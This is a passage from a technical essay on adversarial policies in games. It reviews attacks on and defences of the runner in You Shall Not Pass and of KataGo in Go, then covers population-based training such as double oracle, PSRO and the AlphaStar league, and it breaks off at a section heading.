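No runner in the table dominates another, because the runners' order in one column is reversed in the other. Both repairs worked against the adversary, but against the normal blocker the runner did 31 points worse after masking and 10 points worse after fine-tuning. Gleave's team also fine-tuned a runner against the adversary alone. It won about 90% of its games against the adversary but lost its ability to play against the normal blocker, a common failure of neural networks known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

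Mixing gives a better guarantee against these two blockers than either the original or the masked runner does alone. If the original runner plays with probability p and the masked one otherwise, the win rates are

- 22 + 31p against the normal blocker
- 99 − 85p against the adversary.

The two win rates are equal at p ≈ 0.66, where the mixture wins about 43% against both blockers. The fine-tuned runner also wins 43% against the normal blocker and does far better against the adversary. No mixture of the two older runners achieves both. Playing the original runner 55% of the time and the fine-tuned one otherwise guarantees a win rate of about 48%. These guarantees hold only against the two blockers in the table and mixtures of them, and an attacker could train a third.

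The same figures show that the game isn't transitive. Replacing the normal blocker with the adversary lowers the original runner's win rate by 39 points and raises the masked runner's by 77. If every payoff were the difference between two ratings, the replacement would change every runner's win rate by the same amount. Elo ratings can't fit these results either, because under Elo the same blocker would be harder for every runner to beat.

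The runner does better when it sees less, which is odd. Gleave and colleagues point out that extra information never hurts an ideal Bayesian player, who can always ignore it. A trained network, however, has to learn what to ignore. Volodin suggests that the runner's network never learned which inputs describe its own body and which describe the blocker's. If the two were correlated in training, the runner may have come to use the blocker's pose to keep its balance. Masking would then help by replacing a misleading input with a harmless one. This can't be the whole explanation, because only some poses seem to make the runner fall. A motionless blocker also breaks the usual correlation, but it wins less than 1% of its games.

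### New adversaries

Gleave's team then repeated the original attack, training a new adversary from scratch against each of the two fine-tuned runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had against the original runner. Each fine-tuned runner's worst-case win rate is therefore at most about 14%, even though the runner trained on both blockers won 90% of its games against the first adversary.

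The new adversaries also beat the original runner, which suggests that they exploit a weakness it already had and that fine-tuning failed to remove. A mixture of the original runner and the one fine-tuned on both blockers would therefore lose most of its games to the new adversary trained against the fine-tuned runner, so the 48% guarantee no longer holds once that adversary is on the list.

However, the new adversaries win by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary made it fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning protects against attacks that rely on confusing the victim and forces an adversary to interfere physically. That would be progress, since lying in the runner's way is at least a form of blocking. But a competent runner should be able to step over or around an opponent lying on the ground, and it is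 hard to call the defence successful when the runner wins as rarely as before. Finding out how much of the loss was avoidable would require a runner that beats the new adversaries without becoming easier to beat in some other way.

Gleave's team thought the defence was worth scaling up. They proposed continually adding new opponents to a pool and training each policy against a fixed opponent for a long time before switching. This was meant to make the policies less likely to learn strategies that only work against each other.

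### The CHAI project

Volodin's project tried a version of this idea in the same game. By then Volodin had concluded that the perfect black box didn't exist, partly because of an argument about uncomputability and partly because a game with cycles forces trade-offs between opponents. The project therefore fell back on its more practical standard. If ν₀ is the normal blocker, π the original runner and π′ the defended one, its three conditions are that

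1. J(π′, ν₀) should be about the same as J(π, ν₀)
2. π′ should beat every adversary ν₁, …, νₙ found so far
3. when an attacker trains a new adversary for a reasonable number of steps k, the performance of π′ should not drop significantly.

These conditions are much weaker than dominance over all opponents, but unlike dominance, they can be tested. The first allows a small loss against the normal blocker, which dominance forbids, and whether a runner meets the third depends on the attacker's algorithm, its starting point and the choice of k. Volodin doesn't set thresholds, so two researchers could disagree about whether the same runner passes. The runner that Gleave's team fine-tuned on both blockers clearly meets the second condition and fails the third when k is 20 million steps. It meets the first only if a 10-point loss counts as small.

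Volodin describes the problem as a chain of policies that beat one another, which amounts to the following table of results for the runner:

| | Normal blocker | First adversary | Second adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original runner** | About even | Loses | Wins |
| **Retrained on the first adversary** | Loses | Wins | Not given |
| **Retrained on both blockers** | About even | Wins | Loses |

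An attacker trains the first adversary from scratch against the original runner, and the second from scratch against the runner retrained on both blockers. The results form a cycle: the first adversary beats the original runner, the original runner beats the second adversary, the second adversary beats the retrained runner, and the retrained runner beats the first adversary. Neither runner dominates the other, because each beats an adversary that the other loses to.

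Volodin attributes this chain to earlier work, but one step conflicts with what Gleave's team found. In Volodin's chain the second adversary loses to the original runner, while in the team's experiments the new adversaries also beat it. If the original runner beats the second adversary, retraining has created a new weakness, and mixing old and new runners might remove it. If the original runner also loses, mixing won't help, and the runner needs to learn something that neither version has learned.

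### Training in bursts

In ordinary self-play, an algorithm updates both players after every batch of games, so neither has much time to find a good reply before the other changes. Volodin instead trained in *bursts*, in which one side stays frozen while the other trains for many steps, and then they swap roles. A longer burst gives the learner more time to approach a best response. Since nobody knew the right length, Volodin increased it exponentially during training.

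The defended runner faced the normal blocker in half its games, and in the other half an opponent chosen at random from K adversaries that were learning at the same time. Its training objective was therefore

½ J(π, ν₀) + ½ × (1/K) × [J(π, ν₁) + … + J(π, ν_K)].

This is Volodin's weighted sum with half the weight on the normal blocker and the rest divided equally among the adversaries. The normal blocker stayed frozen throughout so the runner wouldn't forget how to play against it. Volodin also used an *entropy bonus* to make the adversaries more varied. This bonus rewards a policy for choosing actions more randomly, so it tries more of them.

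The runs with different sets of opponents gave different results:

- With one adversary and no normal blocker, the advantage went back and forth. Whichever side was training generally improved, and training didn't converge.
- With one adversary and the normal blocker, the rewards fluctuated at first and then settled.
- With five adversaries, the normal blocker and the entropy bonus, the runner generally lost, and its reward sometimes failed to rise even while it was the one training.

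Stable rewards are encouraging, but they show only that the players had stopped improving against each other. The original runner and its normal blocker had also trained together for a long time, and an adversary trained from scratch still beat the runner.

The runners from the run with five adversaries lost easily to the adversaries from that run and to those from the run with one adversary. The adversaries from the five-adversary run couldn't beat the runners from the one-adversary run. Volodin attributes the failure to the runner having to defend against six different policies with a network no larger than any one of theirs. That may be right, but the runner also played only a tenth of its games against each adversary, and the run used a different entropy bonus from the others. One failed set-up isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, and it is weak evidence against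 training with larger groups of opponents.

The failed run still produced some unusual blockers. Some knocked the runner down with a hand, while others did the splits, sat down and jumped, or fell on their backs or sides. Finding varied attacks is useful for testing later victims, but Volodin had wanted better defences. The central idea showed no clear benefit for defence, as the length of the bursts did not correlate with how robust the runners were.

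### Cycles and contacts

Volodin then played the runners and blockers from these runs against each other, grouped policies with similar results, and drew a graph of who beat whom. Volodin left out the failed run with five adversaries. The graph still contained cycles, which Volodin takes as empirical proof that the game isn't transitive.

The conclusion is right, but the cycles are rather weak evidence for it. The weakest victory in the cycle had a win rate of only 54%, which takes about 600 games to distinguish from an even match at 95% confidence. Volodin reports this as a strength of 8%, the win rate's distance from 50% divided by 50%. The masked runner's results are much more convincing. It does far worse than the original runner against the normal blocker and far better against the adversary. If ratings decided the results, one of the two runners would do better against both opponents.

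The project also counted how often the two robots touched. In one group of match-ups, the blocker's win rate depended on the number of contacts, because it won by tripping the runner. In another, the blocker won without any contact. Volodin regards only the blockers that win without contact as true adversarial policies. Under that definition, the adversaries that tripped Gleave's fine-tuned runners would not count, and one could say that fine-tuning had worked.

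The distinction helps with diagnosis, because a runner that falls over untouched has almost certainly made an avoidable mistake, while one that gets tripped may simply have met a good blocker. But it would be a poor standard for a defence. An attacker trying to win has no reason to avoid contact, and the third condition in Volodin's definition doesn't exempt adversaries that touch the runner.

All these results are preliminary because they come from a draft and a small number of runs in one game. The comparison also relies mainly on policies from the project's own training runs. The experiments with fine-tuned runners showed that a blocker trained against one runner is a weaker test of a second runner than a new adversary trained specifically to beat that second runner.

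Part of the difficulty was practical. Volodin couldn't match the earlier results with the first training library, so the project combined two libraries, one to collect games and the other to update the policies. This setup collected about 400 time steps per second on one processor core, less than half the simulator's own speed. At that rate, the 20 million steps that Gleave's team used for one adversary would take about 14 hours, and a run in bursts trains several policies in turn. Switching to simpler policies, other libraries, or smaller or larger networks didn't raise the rewards.

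For future work, Volodin proposed giving the victim a memory of the adversaries it has met and a good reply to each. During a game, the victim would work out which known adversary its opponent most resembles and use the matching reply. This would address forgetting directly, and it could do much better than a mixture against the two blockers in Gleave's table. A runner that could reliably tell them apart at the start could play as the original against the normal blocker, winning about 53% of its games, and as the masked runner against the adversary, winning about 99%. But the runner would have to recognise its opponent in time. A new adversary could learn to begin like the normal blocker and drop to the ground only after the runner had committed to the wrong reply.

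## Repeated attack and defence in Go

KataGo is a far stronger player than the runner in You Shall Not Pass, and it might also be easier to defend. Its creator, Wu, has been training it to resist the cyclic attack since December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2025), which shares some authors with the earlier *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacks Wu's defence and tries two new ones.

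They expected Go to be one of the easier settings for making a policy robust. An attacker can only play legal moves, one at a time, while someone attacking an image classifier can change every pixel. The defender also knows what to look for, since people can learn the cyclic attack from game records and teach a novice to stop it. And a program can stop throwing away won positions without doing worse against anyone, so it can become more robust without playing less well.

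### Three measures of robustness

Beating every adversary is too strict a test for a Go program, because even a perfect player can lose when playing the disadvantaged colour. Tseng's team instead uses three weaker measures, which Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) define precisely in a longer version under the same title.

*Human robustness* means that no opponent can make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a person would have avoided. The definition uses an imaginary, all-knowing observer who can ask a person of ordinary skill to take over some of the program's moves. The program is human-robust if the person, without hindsight, could never consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The word "intentionally" excludes the accidental protection beginners get from capturing stones that were already dead.

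This definition has to specify the opponents. Otherwise one could invent an opponent that beats every program but resigns as soon as it detects a human's help, and no program would qualify. Leike and Hutter's buddy environments similarly reward a player for acting as one particular policy would.

*Training-compute robustness* is the least computation anyone needs to train an adversary that beats the victim at a chosen rate, without using more computation per move than the victim does. As with exploitability in large games, a successful attack gives an upper bound, but a failed one proves nothing. Anyone could also repeat the victim's own training and get an equally good player, which would win half its games against the victim, so reaching a 50% win rate never takes more computation than training the victim did. An attacker who could copy the victim's weights would reach that rate without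 any training, so Tseng's team keeps the weights hidden, as in the original attack on KataGo.

*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the victim's results improve when it searches more before each move. For comparison, the team plays the victim against a copy of itself that always uses 512 visits. If extra search helps the victim less against an adversary than against this copy, the victim is bad at correcting its mistakes by searching more.

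The team tested each defence with *adaptive attacks*, which are built or retrained against the defended policy itself. Most of the new adversaries started as copies of the original cyclic adversary. For variety, the team started others from an early version that had not yet learned to use rings. The adversaries' networks have about 1 million parameters, compared with 26 to 47 million for the KataGo networks they attacked.

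### Training from hand-written positions

Wu defended KataGo by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Go players online found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo still plays both sides in these games, but it has to deal with rings that would almost never arise otherwise.

This worked against the original adversary. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the project's website, KataGo's May 2023 network beat that adversary in 94.1% of games without any search. But new adversaries did much better, even though KataGo's later networks are superhuman at only 64 visits:

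| KataGo network | New adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May 2023** | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| **December 2023** | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| **December 2023** | Fixed-shape ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| **December 2023** | Fixed-shape ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| **May 2024** | Big ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| **May 2024** | Big ring | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly adds a second stone to a single stone inside the adversary's area, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would normally recapture one stone, but the superko rule forbids this because it would restore the board to what it was before the gift. The adversary can then use the extra move to save a group that should have died. *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. Its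 gift at move 344 let the adversary save a dead group. KataGo was still ahead, but it lost the game by making the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366.

KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input marking the moves they forbid. But in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu notes that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises, because similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games, where a different move order makes them harmless, and superko almost never affects who wins. The disaster is only two or three moves away, so a deeper search usually finds it, and the attack stops working well when KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits.

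In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift and fixed-shape attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the fixed-shape adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits was down from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the big-ring adversary. They measure compute in GPU-days, each equivalent to one V100 graphics processor running for a day. Training the big-ring adversary and all the adversaries it descends from took 9% as much compute as training KataGo. The last stage, against the May 2024 network, took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of KataGo's training compute.

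The weakness that the big-ring adversary exploits probably existed before Wu's patch, and the earlier attack missed it. The big-ring adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% that the fixed-shape adversary won after training against that network.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned all three new attacks from game records and beat the December 2023 network with each. He won with the gift attack only when KataGo didn't search. He needed more than 20 attempts to make the fixed-shape attack work at 512 visits, but the big-ring attack worked on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. An attack that takes a lot of compute to find may therefore be easy to copy.

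These results show that a few examples of an attack aren't enough for a superhuman program to recognise close variants of it. Hand-written positions might still work on a larger scale, since only a few games in a thousand used them.

The May 2024 network seems to be the latest with published results from such attacks. Tseng's team tested it in mid-2024 but didn't test the larger networks that KataGo had begun releasing that May, because the team's modified software couldn't run them. KataGo's networks from 2025 and 2026 may be more robust, but beating the adversaries in the table would be poor evidence of that, since each network there could beat older adversaries and still lost to a new one.

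### Nine rounds

Tseng and colleagues next trained a victim and an adversary in turns for nine rounds. They started with the original cyclic adversary and a 2022 KataGo network that had not been trained against the attack. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against a frozen copy of the new victim. Volodin's bursts were similar but on a far smaller scale.

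Playing 18% of games against the adversary was a compromise. The victim learns from both sides of a self-play game but from only one side of a game against the adversary, so about 90% of its training data comes from self-play. In preliminary runs, reducing that share to 80% or less often seriously damaged the victim's ordinary play, while raising it to 95% or more slowed its learning against the adversary.

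Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary when it used 256 visits. With at least 16 visits, it also generally beat all the earlier adversaries. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play Go very badly, and with only 4 visits it remained vulnerable.

The adversaries also generally beat all the earlier victims, so the results don't form a cycle like the one Volodin described for the runner. Mixing old and new victims would help very little, because the ninth adversary beats all of them, even when they search deeply.

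That adversary builds a small diamond of four stones and lets the victim surround it with a ring. It won 59% of games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained only against victims using up to 512. It also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never played, so the two defences had left some of the same weaknesses.

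Tseng's team puts the ninth adversary's training compute at 7,337 GPU-days, 26% of the victim's 28,296. The victim's total includes KataGo's original training and the adversaries from the first eight rounds. The adversary's total includes the original adversary and the same eight rounds. Its final round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the victim's total, but an outside attacker wouldn't have the eight intermediate adversaries to build on.

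To imitate an outsider, the team trained another adversary against only the ninth victim, starting from a version that had not yet discovered rings. Using less than 5% as much computing as the victim, this adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits. It also discovered rings but built them differently, as *Iterated adversarial training* explains. It encourages the victim to form *bamboo joints*, two pairs of stones separated by a gap of two empty points. These are normally strong because if the opponent plays on one point, the owner can connect the pairs through the other. Late in the game, the adversary threatens to split a joint. The victim connects it, which uses up one of the ring's last liberties, and loses the whole ring. It could have saved the ring by capturing one of the adversary's many exposed stones.

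At 4,096 visits, this adversary won only 4% of its games, and further training didn't help. Another adversary, which often starts by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore provided some protection, at least when the victim searched deeply. However, the original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat deep searches. The ninth adversary wins 42% at 65,536 visits, so the victim clearly still has a weakness for an outsider to find, though finding it may take more computing or a luckier start.

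The ninth victim doesn't dominate the original KataGo, because it plays ordinary Go less well. When both used 4,096 visits, the original won 66% of their games. This loss of strength came from the training method and isn't inherent to Go. Tseng's team accepted it, but Wu, who wants KataGo to be as strong as possible, might not.

Nine rounds did not exhaust the possible attacks, and the network did not learn to handle rings in general from the variety of rings in those rounds. A hundred rounds might have worked better.

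### Changing the network

Wu had blamed KataGo's trouble with rings on its *convolutional* network, in which each layer connects only neighbouring points. Tseng's team tested this by training a program with a *vision transformer* instead, which divides the board into two-by-two patches of points and lets every patch exchange information with every other. The program learned only from games against itself, so it couldn't inherit weaknesses from a convolutional program.

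The vision transformer became a very good player, though it needed more search than KataGo. *Vision transformer* reports that it won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. It lost the other after misplaying a complicated opening that KataGo had needed special training to handle.

Without any new training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retraining took 409 GPU-days, a large amount compared with the 563 used to train the transformer. This doesn't mean that the transformer was especially robust, because it was trained with very little compute. KataGo's 2022 network took nearly forty times as much.

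Tseng and colleagues showed that a program can have this weakness without a convolutional network. Their transformer had only 16 layers, which may be too few to analyse a large ring, but it also failed on a small board, where this should matter less. They constructed an 11×11 position that Black was winning, and at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White only 1.7%. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would cope.

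The team suspects self-play instead, but programs trained on human games can misjudge rings too. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players: a convolutional network and ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They played each network against the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games, although it had never trained by self-play. Large rings are probably too rare in human games as well, so the common cause may be a lack of examples.

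ResTNet lost only 23.91% of games, and it was also the better player in ordinary games. Neither network had trained against the adversary, so changing the network alone brought a big improvement. But Ju and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack. They used an adversary that had learned to beat KataGo, and finding out how robust ResTNet is would require training one against it. The pure transformer also looked safe until Tseng's team retrained the adversary against it. The two programs' losses aren't directly comparable, because ResTNet started with a ring already on the board while the transformer played whole games.

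### What the defences achieved

None of the defended programs is human-robust. An amateur can virtually always stop any of the cyclic attacks by capturing the group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring, and can avoid the gift attack by not giving the stones away.

The results for extra search are more mixed. The victims recover quickly against the gift and bamboo-joint adversaries as they search more. Extra search helps less against the strongest cyclic adversaries than against a copy of the victim using 512 visits. More search would therefore protect against some of the attacks but not the best ones.

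### The cost of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is cheap to defend against any fixed attack, but that the defences don't generalise to new ones. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the victims. These are the figures for each round, with the deepest search the adversary faced in training:

| Round | Training the victim (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | Victim's deepest search (visits) |
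|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| **2** | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| **3** | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| **4** | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| **5** | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| **6** | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| **7** | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| **8** | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| **9** | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| **Total** | 282 | 5,114 | |

The exact ratio doesn't mean much, because the team had no consistent rule for when to stop training an adversary and probably wasted 420 GPU-days in round 4 on a poor choice of training opponents. Without that waste, the ratio would be about 17. But defending took less compute than attacking in every round, usually by a factor of ten or more, so the general conclusion seems to hold.

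Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on who pays to find the attacks. When outside researchers report attacks to Wu for free, he can patch KataGo at little cost. A developer who wants to find the attacks first has to pay for both attack and defence, and nearly all the money goes on attacking. The developer also has to find and fix every serious weakness, while an attacker needs only one that remains. The team therefore thinks the balance favours attackers, even though each patch is cheap.

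In the first two rounds, the adversaries progressed to victims using 1,024 visits with a few hundred GPU-days of training each, while in rounds 5 to 8 they never got beyond 64 visits. The later victims were not as hard to attack as the table suggests, since the ninth adversary beats all the earlier victims at 4,096 visits. The team thinks some of the middle adversaries got stuck improving the first attack they found when better ones existed. If a developer had stopped after round 8, the weak eighth adversary would have made the defence look much better than it was.

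The evidence that the defences generalise badly is stronger. A person who can deal with one ring can almost certainly deal with the others, because they all pose the same problem, but the network seems to treat them as many separate problems. Wu's comment on *Beyond the Board* lists some of the ways rings differ, including their size, whether they enclose an eye (an empty point that helps keep a group alive), whether the group inside is alive, and how many liberties each group has. An adversary tends to find one or two of the network's mistakes, more or less arbitrarily, and nothing pushes it to find more.

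As a rough illustration, suppose that ten yes-or-no features mattered and that the network had to learn every combination separately. There would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of ring. An adversary in the nine rounds took about 570 GPU-days on average, so finding one attack of each kind would take around 580,000 GPU-days, or 14 times the training of KataGo's May 2024 network. This is probably too pessimistic, since learning about one ring must help with some others, but it shows why adding one attack at a time could take very long.

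Tseng's team still thinks that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. They suggest finding attacks with more efficient methods, such as *latent adversarial training*, which disturbs a network's internal activity directly instead of searching for moves that cause a failure. It would be better to have a training method that generalizes from a few attacks, but they don't have one. They also recommend training against populations of opponents, which might discover strategies like the cyclic attack without anyone having to look for them. Finally, they suggest letting the victim keep learning while it is under attack, so that the adversary no longer has a fixed target.

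## Training against a population of opponents

In a game with cycles, training against one opponent at a time can bring a learner back to policies it has already abandoned. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to the best response to its previous policy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new policy always beats the previous one, so the learner seems to improve, but every policy it adopts loses every game to some opponent.

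The obvious remedy is to keep training against old opponents. In *fictitious play*, each new policy is a best response to an equal mixture of all earlier policies. In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture converges to a minimax policy. But with equal weights, the learner wastes many games on opponents it already beats, so most later methods choose the weights more carefully.

### The double oracle algorithm

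McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the *double oracle* algorithm in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003). Their example is a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent watches through cameras the robot can't detect. The robot's policies are paths, and the opponent's are camera positions. The full payoff table is enormous, but given the probability of each camera position, ordinary route-planning software finds the best path quickly. A procedure that returns a best response is called an *oracle*, and the algorithm uses one for each player.

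Each player starts with a single policy. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Solve the *restricted game*, in which the players can use only the policies collected so far. This gives a mixed policy for each player.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's mixed policy, searching the full game.
3. Stop if both best responses are already in the collection. Otherwise, add them.

This is what happens in rock-paper-scissors if both players start with rock alone:

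| Round | Policies allowed | Solution of the restricted game | Best response in the full game | Limits on the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Rock | Always rock | Paper | −1 to 1 |
| **2** | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | −1 to 1 |
| **3** | Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | All three tie | 0 to 0 |

In round 2, paper beats rock and ties with itself, so neither player has a reason to use rock. Both players then add scissors, which beats paper. In round 3, no move earns more than 0 against an even mixture of the three. Both players already have every best response, so the algorithm stops.

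The limits in the last column come from the best responses. The most the player can get against the opponent's mixture is an upper limit on the value of the game, and the least the player's own mixture can get against any opponent is a lower limit. In practice, one can stop when the two limits are close enough.

When the algorithm stops, its answer is correct for the full game. Each player's best response to the other's mixture is already in the restricted game, so neither can gain by switching to any other policy. In a finite game the algorithm must stop, because every round before the last adds at least one new policy from a finite set.

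Rock-paper-scissors is a worst case for the algorithm, because the game's only equilibrium uses every policy. But in the robot problem, on a map of 54 by 45 cells with 328 possible camera placements, the algorithm finished in 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took 104 seconds. McMahan and colleagues expected such savings because many policies, such as paths with long detours, never need to enter the collection.

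### Games that take too many rounds

Zhang and Sandholm (2024) write in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to reach strong play, even in games too large to enumerate. But they prove that some simple games take exponentially many rounds.

In one of these games, both players pick a number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The minimax policy is to pick the highest number. Suppose both players start by picking 0. The best response is 1, since it earns 2 points and any larger number earns only 1. Once both players pick 1, the best response is 2, and so on up to n − 1.

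If the players enter their numbers as 30 binary digits, without seeing each other's digits, the game lasts only 30 moves, but the algorithm would still need more than a billion rounds. Until the algorithm adds the highest number, an opponent can always win 2 points by going one higher, so the policy after 500 million rounds would be exactly as exploitable as the first one.

In other slow games, the algorithm can get close to an equilibrium much sooner than it reaches an exact one. If one player tries to guess a string of binary digits that the other chooses, an exact equilibrium needs every possible string, but Zhang and Sandholm show that the algorithm gets within ε of an equilibrium after roughly 1/ε rounds.

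### Learned best responses

Most games of interest have no oracle. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which uses deep reinforcement learning instead. A new network learns to beat the opponent's existing policies, which stay frozen. Before each game, the program draws one of these policies at random according to the current mixture. After training, the network joins the population, and the program fills in its row of the payoff table by simulating games.

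PSRO also leaves open how to choose the mixture. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the learner that cycles, equal weights give fictitious play, and using an equilibrium of the restricted game gives double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues preferred rules that give every policy at least a small probability, so that new policies also learn to play against opponents that no equilibrium would use.

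Replacing the oracle with a learner removes the guarantee, because a network may fail to beat the mixture due to poor training even when some other policy would beat it. The bounds on the value become unreliable for the same reason. Training can also keep producing slightly different networks that add nothing useful, so the process may run for a very long time even though the number of policies is finite.

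Training against a population still helped in practice. In Laser Tag, two players move around a small maze and score by hitting each other with light beams. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of policies together, in runs that differed only in the random seed. When they swapped partners between runs, the pairs' total score fell by 34% on one map and 72% on a larger one. With a parallel version of PSRO that trained ten levels of policies, the drops were 5.5% and 15%. The drops show how much two policies trained only together can come to depend on each other's behavior. They don't measure exploitability, because the game isn't zero-sum in this version, where a player who is hit loses no points.

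The results in Leduc poker were more mixed. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of a neural-network version of fictitious play, but then levelled off, and fictitious play ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because PSRO mixes whole policies before the game starts, while fictitious play learns the right probabilities for decisions deep in the game. PSRO won more against a set of fixed opponents, however. Training against a population can therefore help a policy exploit many kinds of player without bringing its worst case close to the value of the game.

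### Choosing which policies to add

Double oracle's second round in rock-paper-scissors shows a weakness in how it chooses the mixture. With only rock and paper available, its solution is to play paper every time, which loses 1 point per game to scissors. Playing rock a third of the time and paper otherwise would lose at most a third of a point per game on average. The restricted game doesn't show this advantage because it doesn't include scissors.

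Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that for any rule that chooses the mixture using only the payoffs among policies already in the population, there are games of every size in which the process either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every policy first. In some of these games, other mixtures would reach an equilibrium in a few rounds, but finding them requires payoffs that nobody has measured yet.

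They instead judge a population by its *population exploitability*, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its members can achieve against the full game. For a population of rock and paper, this is one third. At each step, their method trains responses to several mixtures, estimates what the population exploitability would be with each response added, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. It also keeps the opponent it trained to make that estimate.

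Zhang and colleagues tested the method in the card game Goofspiel with 13 cards, giving every method the same total amount of play. After 154 million steps, its estimated population exploitability was 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with the usual equilibrium mixture and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. Measuring exploitability exactly takes too much computation in a game this large, so these figures depend on learned attackers and may be too low for every method. The ranking is more believable than the numbers because the method also had lower population exploitability in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, though it had no advantage in the tiny game of Kuhn poker.

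A weakness may also appear only in some environments. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which chooses opponents and maps together, favouring pairs in which the learner seems to fall furthest short of the reward it could earn. In Laser Tag and a car-racing game, picking the hardest opponent and the hardest map separately could miss the hardest pair.

### The AlphaStar league

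The best-known population is the one DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. In the game, two players build up economies and armies in real time, each choosing one of three races with different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how every policy began by imitating human games and then trained in a *league*, which saved frozen copies of its members as they learned. After 44 days, the league contained almost 900 policies.

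Twelve policies were learning at any time, in three roles:

- Three *main agents*, one for each race, were the policies that DeepMind actually wanted. They played 35% of their games by self-play and most of the rest against past members of the league.
- Three *main exploiters* trained only to beat the main agents, practising on older versions when the current ones were too strong.
- Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that beat the whole league.

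An exploiter doesn't need to be a good all-round player. Once a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the policy trained to imitate humans, so it had to look for a weakness again. League exploiters had a 25% chance of a reset each time the league saved them.

The main agents also had to play these exploiters often enough to learn from them. In a league of 900 with equal weights, a single exploiter would appear in about one game in 900, so a main agent could lose every game against it with almost no effect on its overall win rate. AlphaStar instead weighted each past opponent by (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the main agent's chance of beating it and p is a positive constant. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time appears 25 times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time.

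Smaller experiments on one map suggest that these choices mattered. Plain self-play produced a policy with a high Elo rating, but its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that kept training against old opponents. Vinyals's team also compared whole leagues, using each league's best mixture of members against the others. A league of main agents alone scored 6%, compared with 35% when main exploiters were added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

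AlphaStar's worst-case performance is much less clear. Its final versions ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but those players didn't know whom they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the matches don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. The comparison of leagues covers only opponents that some league had already produced. It also scores a mixture of many players, whereas a human opponent faced a single main agent, which could have a weakness that doesn't show in the mixture's score.

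The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which Vinyals's team takes as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. The decline could also mean that the exploiters became worse at finding weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* supports this second explanation, reporting that exploiters trained towards specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. AlphaStar's main agent later proved fragile against some uncommon strategies.

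### A test with new adversaries

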